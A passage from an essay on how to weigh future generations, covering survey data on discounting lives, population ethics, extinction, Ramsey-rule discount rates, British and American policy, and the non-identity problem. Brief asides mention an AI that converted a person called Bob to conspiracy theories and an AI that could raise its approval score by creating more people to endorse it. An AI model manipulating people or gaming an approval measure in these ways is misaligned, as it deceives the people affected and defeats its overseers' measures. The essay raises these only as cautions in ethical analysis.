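Cropper's questions may have nudged people too. An interviewer who begins by offering a choice between saving 100 lives now and 200 later hints that later lives might be worth less. The order of the questions also affected the answers. The half of the national sample who chose between sums of money before choosing between lives had initial discount rates for lives about a fifth higher than those of people who considered lives first.

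I think each version of the question is useful. Asking whether a death in 100 years is as bad as a death next year is probably a better way to measure w, because it removes most of the doubt about whether a programme will work. But "equally bad" is also an easy, respectable answer that commits nobody to anything. Choosing between programmes is closer to what a voter faces, because voters also have to consider whether a programme will work. Neither question involves a real sacrifice. Freitas-Groff and Makkar (2024), in *Positive Time Preference and Intergenerational Equity*, designed an experiment that would improve on this by having participants decide how many meals and how much clean water a real donation would provide now or in twenty years.

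It also helps to ask about concern for future generations separately from doubts about policy. In *How much do we value future generations*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020) asked people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China whether they cared about future generations, and most said they did. The researchers asked separately about support for costly policies, beliefs about whether the policies would work, and trust in institutions. Someone can care a great deal about floods in 2090 and still vote against a flood tax because they expect the government to waste the money.

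### Is it good to add people?

Both of Cropper's programmes save people who will exist whatever the government does. Population ethics deals with choices that change how many people exist, or which people do. Many philosophers are drawn to Jan Narveson's slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Most also think it is bad to create someone who will be miserable. Philosophers call this pair of views the asymmetry.

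The public doesn't seem to share it. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 369 Americans to imagine adding one person to a world that was either empty or held 10 billion people whose lives were neither good nor bad. Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 as neutral.

| Person added | To an empty world | To a full world |
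|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | 5.64 | 4.74 |
| Extremely unhappy | 2.38 | 3.14 |

Caviola and colleagues found that people judged adding a happy person to be about as good as adding an unhappy person was bad. An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which they review, found a similar pattern. Nearly three-quarters of his respondents thought that a couple deciding whether to have a child should consider the prospect of both a happy life and a miserable one. Only 15 percent thought that misery alone was relevant.

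Questions about whole populations produced a different pattern. Using the same happiness scale, Caviola and colleagues asked 91 people what share of a world of 1,000 people would have to be extremely happy, with the rest extremely unhappy, for it to be better that the world existed. The average answer was 72 percent. Yet if each happy person adds as much value as each unhappy person takes away, 501 happy people should be enough. This looks like another failure of adding up, although the two questions went to different groups and a seven-point scale may be too crude to show a small asymmetry. Caviola and colleagues reply that judging a change to a world is a different task from judging the finished world, so someone can reasonably hold both views.

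The share of happy people required also depends on how the happiness and unhappiness are described. When the happiness was like falling in love and the unhappiness like torture, people wanted about three happy people for each unhappy one. When both were mild and Caviola and colleagues stressed that they were equally intense, the ratio fell to about 1.6, and the most common answer was 51 percent happy people. But when researchers asked at what ratio people would push a button to create a new world, the average was roughly 100 to 1, according to Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. A few enormous answers could have raised that average a lot. Still, people may well require a higher ratio to create a world than to call an existing one worthwhile.

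People do not simply want as many happy people as possible. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between civilisations that differed only in size, with no shortage of planets or resources. People preferred 10,000 happy inhabitants to 1,000, but slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. Some worried about overcrowding, although the researchers had told them to assume there would be none. The median answer for the ideal size of an *unhappy* civilisation was 100, although presumably it should have been zero.

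In other experiments, people cared about average happiness as well as the total. They even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers were slightly less miserable than everyone else. Prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with the better total. An AI would therefore learn a different population ethics from quick answers than from reflective ones. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the study for the Unjournal, has only weak confidence in the finding that people reject the asymmetry, because he expects their views to depend on which populations they can choose between.

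### How bad would extinction be?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was bigger than the difference between the two wars. He thought the opposite, because only the second war would end human history.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction by asking participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The table gives the share who chose the difference between the second and third.

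| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| The victims become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what would have come later. The zebra and sterility versions were meant to weaken the focus on immediate deaths, and the reminder was meant to counter the neglect of the future. The sterility result is less certain than the others because the difference from the basic version wasn't quite significant in the American sample. People given the last version were reminded of the future and also told that it would be good.

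A low percentage in the top row doesn't mean that people place no value on the future. Let D be the harm of killing everyone alive, and F the further loss if humanity has no future. If humanity recovers from the smaller catastrophe, that catastrophe costs 0.8D, and going from there to extinction costs another 0.2D + F. The second difference is greater only when

F > 0.6D

So a participant could think that losing the whole future is as bad as killing half the people on Earth and still give the majority answer. Some participants may also have doubted that humanity would recover, since the basic version didn't mention recovery.

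Schubert and colleagues think more reflection might change people's minds, because participants who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. A newer set of studies, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), gives less reason to expect a change in priorities. Between 66 and 70 percent of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample called extinction within a century bad, and about a quarter called it neither good nor bad. In Schubert's American survey, 78 percent called extinction bad.

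The median American thought the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent, and that it would have to be 30 percent before prevention should be society's highest priority. Coleman and colleagues then tried to shift these views. Some people first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, which cut the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent. Others spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of a disaster by its size. Neither exercise changed how people ranked extinction against problems such as healthcare and homelessness.

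People's answers changed more when they compared extinction with other problems. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When a later sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, between transport and law and order.

### Concern, numbers and legacy

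Suppose a retired teacher in Ohio can vote for a flood barrier that will protect her town in 2090. She may vote yes because she thinks a drowning then would be as bad as one now. Surveys about saving lives are meant to measure this concern for people who will exist anyway. She may also think it is good for the town to have more inhabitants, the kind of value Caviola and colleagues study. Or she may want to protect the school where she taught and the house her granddaughter will inherit.

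Economists call the wish to leave wealth to one's heirs a bequest motive. In one type of economic model, the present generation discounts risks to later generations at the rate at which it would trade its own consumption for a bequest. If a teacher would give up $100 only if her granddaughter received at least $300 in 25 years, the rate is ln(3)/25, or 4.4 percent a year. But that rate applies only to the teacher and one granddaughter. A childless neighbour who plans to leave nothing might care more than the teacher does about strangers in 2090, and someone who saved for a long retirement but died early may leave a large estate unintentionally.

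A single vote for the barrier doesn't show which of these motives led to it, but other choices can. If moving the residents uphill would protect everyone but not the school, then of the two motives, only her attachment to the school would give her a reason to prefer the barrier. Extinction surveys also mix the motives. When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, the most strongly endorsed reasons included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Of these, only the duty to protect future generations is clearly about people who come later.

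### What present answers could teach an AI

Applying these results to AI is an inference. An AI could learn from such surveys how much people today will sacrifice for later generations, and which doubts make them reluctant. That would help it predict which policies people would support, but it is a poor guide to what is good for the people affected. The figure of 44 lives for one describes the preferences of Marylanders in 1990, and a person who dies of pollution in 2090 loses as much whatever those preferences were.

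Suppose an AI has to choose between saving 1,000 people now and 40,000 people in a century. Under the median trade-off of 44 future lives to one present life, the 40,000 count as about 909 present lives, so the AI saves the 1,000. If it had learned from one of Frederick's versions of the question in which people treated generations equally, it would save the 40,000. The developers' choice of wording would therefore determine which group the AI saves, perhaps without their noticing.

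The AI could also count the same doubt twice. A respondent might require six lives saved in 25 years to match one saved now because she gives the later programme a 50 percent chance of working and gives later lives a third of the weight of present ones. An AI that reads her answer as a weight of one-sixth, and then multiplies by its own 50 percent estimate, would value each promised life at a twelfth of a present one. To avoid this, developers would have to ask people separately about the programme's chances and the importance of the lives.

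What people say about their own lives is probably better evidence of future people's interests than what they say about future lives. People now want to avoid pain, hunger and early death, and it would be surprising if their great-grandchildren didn't. But this evidence is much weaker for less basic interests. It can't show how much income people in 2090 would give up to keep a forest they had grown up beside, or whether they would miss a forest that was gone before they were born. Their tastes will depend partly on what earlier generations leave them, and perhaps on decades of conversation with AI systems.

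## How are values assigned to people who cannot be asked?

Nobody can survey the people of 2090, but a government planning a flood barrier or a nuclear waste store still has to compare the project's cost today with its benefits to them. Analysts therefore assign a value to what future people stand to gain or lose, usually with a formula. Some towns have instead asked living residents to speak for future residents.

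### The Ramsey rule

The formula goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. It gives the social discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which an analysis reduces the weight of future costs and benefits:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, the discount analysts apply to something only because it happens later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The term η measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

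Only δ gives later people less weight for living later. The ηg term reflects the expectation that they will be richer and so need an extra dollar less. If they were poorer than us, g would be negative and ηg would increase the weight of their gains. Ramsey thought a positive δ was ethically indefensible.

### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 Nicholas Stern led a review of climate change for the British government and chose δ by ethical argument. He thought a person's date of birth was no reason to count them for less, so he set δ at 0.1 percent, only to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive. The economist William Nordhaus chose values that would match the returns investors earn.

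| | δ | η | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |

At a constant discount rate of 1.4 percent, preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $247,000 today. At 5.5 percent, it is worth about $4,100. Nordhaus's rate falls over time as growth slows, so the real gap between his valuation and Stern's was smaller, but still large enough to explain most of their disagreement. Stern called for deep cuts in emissions straight away, while Nordhaus favoured modest cuts that deepened later. When Nordhaus used Stern's discounting in his own model, he also got deep early cuts.

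The best argument for using market returns is that there are other ways to help future people. If $4,100 invested at 5.5 percent would grow to $1 million in a century, then spending $200,000 to prevent the damage looks like a poor way to help. But the argument holds only if someone actually invests the $4,100, every government for a hundred years leaves it alone, and the money goes to the people who suffer the damage.

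Market returns also reveal the preferences of only those people alive now, who are mostly saving for themselves and their families. A return of 5.5 percent reveals only the sum of the terms. With growth of 2 percent, a δ of 0.1 percent and an η of 2.7 would fit it just as well as Nordhaus's values, so we can't tell from the return whether investors care less about later people or expect them to be rich.

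Stern's approach has the opposite weakness. Its critics asked why one economist's ethical views should decide how much a whole country saves. His η of 1 is also an ethical choice, and it is fairly low for someone worried about inequality, since a higher η would do more to protect today's poor from paying to benefit richer future generations.

### What experts recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts on these questions in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). Most of the experts did not follow the simple Ramsey rule when they recommended a discount rate. Even so, more than three-quarters found the median recommendation of 2 percent acceptable. In the 2015 version, individual recommendations ranged from 0 to 10 percent, with a mean of 2.27 percent, and over 90 percent of the experts would accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent.

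A later survey by Nesje, Freeman and colleagues added philosophers. They and the economists tended to support similar climate policies, but for different reasons. This is encouraging for a government that needs to choose a discount rate, but less helpful for an AI that has to apply the experts' reasons to a case they never considered. Experts who agree on a 2 percent rate for a sea wall could disagree about a policy that changes how many people are born.

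The range from 1 to 3 percent sounds narrow, but over long periods it isn't. With continuous discounting, a benefit that arrives in t years has a weight of

e^(−rt)

Suppose a programme will save a million lives in 200 years, and analysts discount the lives directly.

| Yearly rate | A million lives in 200 years count as |
|---|---|
| 1% | 135,000 |
| 2% | 18,000 |
| 3% | 2,500 |
| 7% | less than one |

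Two experts with respectable views could therefore differ by a factor of about 55. With most people's parameter values, most of the discount rate comes from ηg, which reflects that an extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer. It is much harder to believe that richer people lose less by dying.

### Current British and American rules

Britain's guidance has long made this distinction. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets the standard rate at 3.5 percent, the sum of 0.5 for pure time preference, 1 for catastrophic risk and 2 for growth. It omits the growth term for effects on health and life, which lowers the rate to 1.5 percent. Saving a life in 50 years therefore counts about half as much as saving one today, while a pound in 50 years counts about a fifth as much as a pound today. For projects lasting more than 50 years, analysts also had to repeat the calculation without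 pure time preference, a rule that HM Treasury traces to Stern.

The government has since cut the standard rate to 3 percent, following a review that it commissioned from two economists. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, begin with an updated Ramsey rule. They keep δ at 0.5 percent, raise η to 1.25, lower growth to 1.5 percent and subtract half a point for the risk of rare economic disasters:

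0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent

They then compare this with other evidence, including the inflation-adjusted yield on government bonds, which was slightly over 2 percent, and settle on 2 percent. The last 1 percent is for risk, because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well. Projects whose benefits come in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics, would get a rate of 1.5 percent instead.

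This method borrows from both Stern and Nordhaus. Freeman and Groom think people often exaggerate the gap between the ethical and market approaches, and the two currently give similar answers. But when they differ, someone still has to decide which to trust, and according to the review, good evidence on the public's pure time preference is scarce.

Freeman and Groom are sceptical of using any discount rate for the very long term. Beyond 125 years, they recommend a detailed study of how a project would affect people's welfare, because a tiny error in the rate would outweigh everything else. They would also drop the extra calculation without pure time preference and publish the undiscounted effects year by year, so that people can discuss fairness separately. This seems a clear improvement, because readers who see only "2,500 equivalent deaths" may not realise that the figure stands for a million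 deaths in 2226, which they might object to. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

American policy has moved the other way. An executive order by President Trump revoked the Biden administration's 2023 version of Circular A-4, which governs how federal agencies assess regulations, and restored the 2003 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. This brought back discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, which the 2023 version had replaced with a single rate of 2 percent. The 2023 version had applied to new proposals only since March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so it lasted about a year.

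A separate circular, A-94, covers federal programmes and public investment. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) withdrew the circular's 2023 version too and reinstated the 1992 version. The White House budget office issued new discount rates in March 2026, but only for decisions such as whether to lease or buy, not for regulation or the benefit-cost analysis of public investment (OMB, 2026).

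Official practice gave future people less weight in 2025 than in 2024, although nobody had discovered that they mattered less. An AI that learned the value of later lives from official practice would have learned a different value depending on the country and the year, which is a reason to keep the discount rate visible as a separate assumption.

### Putting a price on later lives

Governments often convert lives into money before discounting them, using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average the change prevents one death, and together they would pay

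$100 × 100,000 = $10 million

which is the value of a statistical life for that group. It isn't what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. Economists estimate it from the extra wages that people demand for dangerous jobs, and from surveys. The surveys are prone to scope insensitivity, as in the case of drinking water, so the figure can depend heavily on the size of the risk they describe.

Richer people will generally pay more for safety, so analysts usually raise the figure as incomes grow. If ε is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1 percent, then

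future value = present value × (future income / present income)^ε

If a country values each life at $10 million and then becomes twice as rich, that value rises to $20 million with an ε of 1 and to about $14 million with an ε of 0.5.

This increase offsets part of the discounting. The value of a life grows at a rate of εg while the weight of each dollar shrinks at δ + ηg, so the net rate for lives is

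δ + (η − ε)g

If ε equals η, growth (g) drops out and only pure time preference (δ) is left. Suppose δ is 0.5 percent, η is 1 and g is 2 percent. The million lives in 200 years then count as about 368,000 if ε is 1, as 50,000 if ε is 0.5, and as 6,700 if analysts forget to raise the value of a life as incomes grow. The estimate of ε, which measures how spending on safety varies with income, seems technical but can matter as much as the ethical dispute over δ.

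Freeman and Groom recommend this approach for British health projects instead of the separate health rate. If the value of health grows by 2 percent a year and analysts discount it at 3.5 percent, the result is almost the same as discounting a constant value at 1.5 percent. They suggest growth of about 2 percent might do as a default, but want researchers to measure how much the value rises with income.

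Any estimate of how future people would value their lives has to come from people alive today. Researchers compare richer and poorer workers, or richer and poorer countries, and assume that future people will resemble today's rich. But people with better medicine might become much more cautious, or might stop worrying about risks that frighten us. Oddly, US agencies have generally used the same value for rich and poor people's lives within a given year, because doing otherwise would be offensive, but they let the value rise with income from one generation to the next. If a disaster made future people poorer, the formula would assign their lives a lower value.

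### Counting people in climate models

Discounting settles how much each later person's gains count. A climate model also has to settle whether it matters how many people there are. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, compared two answers in 2017, using the model that Nordhaus developed. If N is the number of people alive in a period, u is their average wellbeing and β is the discount factor, the model can maximise either

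total: the sum over time of β^t × N_t × u_t

or

average: the sum over time of β^t × u_t

Suppose warming will lower everyone's wellbeing by one unit in 2100. If there are 8 billion people then, the total loss is 8 billion units, and if there are 16 billion, it is twice as large. The average falls by one unit in both cases. In a model that counts total wellbeing, a larger projected population therefore makes the case for cutting emissions much stronger.

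Scovronick and colleagues estimated the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, under the United Nations' high and low population forecasts. Using the high forecast instead of the low one raised the estimate for 2025 by 85 percent when they counted total wellbeing, but by only 5 percent when they counted average wellbeing. In both cases, the recommended peak temperature was lower for a larger population, partly because more people produce more emissions.

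The population is an input in this comparison, so the model doesn't need a judgment about whether it would be good for 8 billion more people to exist. The only question is whether hurting 16 billion people is worse than hurting 8 billion. Most people would say yes, including many who are neutral about creating happy people, and for that question the total seems the better guide. The issue is harder when governments can influence the population. Scovronick and colleagues found that slower population growth would greatly reduce the cost of cutting emissions, but whether it would make the world better overall again depended on which sum they used.

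In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) offer "deflationary" responses to the worry that governments must solve population ethics before they can act. Such a response might work if every reasonable way of counting people recommended cutting emissions as fast as is practical, because the disagreement would then make no difference to this decade's policy. An AI could likewise check whether its recommendation holds under every method of counting, but it would still need an answer for cases where the methods disagree.

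### Speaking for the future

Another way to represent later generations is to appoint someone to argue for them. Wales, for example, has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. The most extensive experiments come from Future Design, which the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and others began in Japan in the 2010s. Participants in this research programme play "imaginary future generations".

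In a laboratory study published in 2017, Kamijo, Saijo and their colleagues had small groups of people make a decision one after another, with each group standing for a generation. One option paid the group more money but reduced what later groups could earn. In some groups, one member was assigned to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. Of the groups with a negotiator, 60 percent chose the option that protected later groups, compared with 28 percent of those without one.

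When the town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, was making real plans for its future, some groups of residents discussed them as themselves, while others imagined that they were living there in 2060. Keishiro Hara and his colleagues reported in 2019 that the present-day groups concentrated on current needs, while the 2060 groups were more willing to take on difficult, long-term projects. Many of the measures in the joint plan they negotiated came from the 2060 groups. But this was a small exercise in one town, and the participants who agreed on the plan in a workshop had not yet paid for it.

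Some versions simulate hindsight by having people look back on the present. Shibly Shahrier, Koji Kotani and Saijo asked participants in a game like Kamijo's to imagine that they belonged to the next generation and say what they would want the current one to do. The participants then made the real decision from their own position. This made them more likely to protect the next group. Yoshinori Nakagawa and colleagues had participants practise by reviewing decisions that earlier generations had made and writing advice to them. The participants then imagined themselves in the future and wrote advice to the present. Their policy preferences also shifted in favour of later generations.

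These experiments are good evidence that taking on a role changes what people choose, but not of what future people will think. In the laboratory, the negotiator knew that the next group wanted money. Someone who plays a resident of 2060 has to guess what that resident would want, based on present-day values and information. For example, a resident in 1975 playing the people of 2020 might have demanded more parking.

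Participants who argue for long-term projects may also be doing so only because they were just told to speak for the future. The imaginary residents of 2060 won't pay the taxes they recommend or live with the results, so their requests may suffer from hypothetical bias, like other survey answers.

Researchers could at least test how well people play this kind of role. They could have 25-year-olds play 70-year-olds from their own town and compare the answers with those of real 70-year-olds. If the players did badly, it would be hard to trust them to speak for people who don't exist yet. If they did well, that would support the method only modestly, because the players can talk to today's 70-year-olds but not to future people.

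A language model could play the resident of 2060 more cheaply than a person could, and would probably be just as fluent about 2260. It presumably has the same limits as a human player, since everyone whose writing it learned from lived before the period in question. It might be useful for raising objections that planners had overlooked, but it shouldn't count as an extra vote.

### Glad to exist

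Waiting could allow some guesses about what future people would want to be checked. In 2060, someone could ask the residents of Yahaba whether the town chose well. This may not work for decisions whose effects last longer, because those decisions also help determine who will be there to answer.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made this argument famous in 1984 as the non-identity problem. Each person came from one particular egg and sperm, so if their parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. The differences spread with each generation, and after a couple of centuries there may be nobody alive who would have existed under the other policy.

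Suppose a valley can either limit how much groundwater its farmers pump or let them pump freely. Free pumping makes the present generation richer but leaves the valley much drier in 200 years. Suppose also that wellbeing is measured on a scale where anything above zero is a life the person is glad to have.

| In 200 years | Limited pumping | Free pumping |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 million people | 1 million different people |
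| Average wellbeing | 80 | 60 |
| Glad to exist | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Would prefer the other policy if it meant never being born | Hardly any | Hardly any |

Free pumping looks like the worse choice for the future, but the people in the dry valley can't say it made them worse off, because they would not have existed under limited pumping. If an AI asked them in 200 years whether they were glad of the decision, most could sincerely and correctly say yes. The people in the green valley would say the same about limited pumping. Both policies therefore pass the test of hindsight endorsement, and under that test the present generation could choose whichever is better for itself.

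This case differs from Bob's, because Bob existed before the AI converted him to conspiracy theories and could have objected. It is closer to the case of Harman's parents, who will love whichever child they have, except that here the choice created the people who approve of it. The only people who might have had a complaint about free pumping are the million who would have lived in the green valley, and they never existed, whereas researchers in the psychiatric studies could at least have tried harder to reach the patients who dropped out.

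The problem gets worse if an AI adds up approval. Suppose free pumping also led to a population of 2 million. It would then receive about twice as many endorsements as limited pumping, even though each person's life was worse. The AI could raise its score by creating more people to approve of it. Total wellbeing would also be higher under free pumping, at 120 million units compared with 80 million, while average wellbeing would be higher under limited pumping, at 80 units compared with 60.

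Later approval can still identify a policy that leaves people so badly off that they wish they had never been born, but that is a very low standard. The problem is smaller over shorter periods, because many of the people who will be living with today's decisions in 2060 are already alive, so those decisions don't affect whether they exist.

### Replies to the non-identity problem

Parfit's first response was that a choice can be worse without being worse *for* anyone. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than the people who would otherwise have lived. This gives the natural answer about the valley when the populations are equal. If they differ, answering requires a full theory of population ethics. One such theory ranks outcomes by total wellbeing, but it implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large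 enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish.

Other philosophers say that the people in the dry valley do have a complaint. James Woodward argued in the 1980s that an action can violate someone's rights even if it leaves them no worse off overall. Seana Shiffrin later argued that harming a person means putting them in a bad condition, such as pain or illness, whether or not they would otherwise have been better off. Both arguments are strong if the farmers leave behind poisoned water that makes people ill. They are weaker if the valley is merely less pleasant than it might have been, because it is unclear that anybody has a right to a wellbeing of 80.

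Caspar Hare proposed in 2007 that we can care about people under a description. A planner for the valley can try to make things go well for "the residents in 200 years", whoever they turn out to be, much as a road safety official tries to reduce next year's injuries without knowing who will be driving. On this view, limited pumping is better for the residents even though it isn't better for any particular resident. This fits how planners already think, but a critic can fairly ask why the description should matter morally if no individual gains.

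David Boonin argues that if free pumping harms nobody and violates nobody's rights, it isn't wrong. Most people try to avoid this conclusion, and few find it easy to believe about a policy that degrades a whole valley to make people richer now. But he is right that each way of avoiding it creates problems elsewhere.

An AI designer who wants to use later verdicts has a practical reason to prefer Parfit's or Hare's reply, because both give the people of the valley something useful to report. They can say whether they are healthy, whether they have enough water and how their lives are going, though not whether the policy was better for them than its alternative. The designer can compare their answers with what was likely under the other policy. They can also say whether the earlier generation behaved fairly, which is a separate question from whether they are glad of the result, as it was for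 the child of Howard's gambling parent.

Even these reports would need careful interpretation. The people of the dry valley grew up without the river, and may rate their lives 8 out of 10, just as the people of the green valley would have. Only one of the two populations will ever exist, so the other's ratings can only be predicted. The reports would also come 200 years after the farmers have to decide, so whoever decides now must still predict how well those people will live and choose how much that should count.
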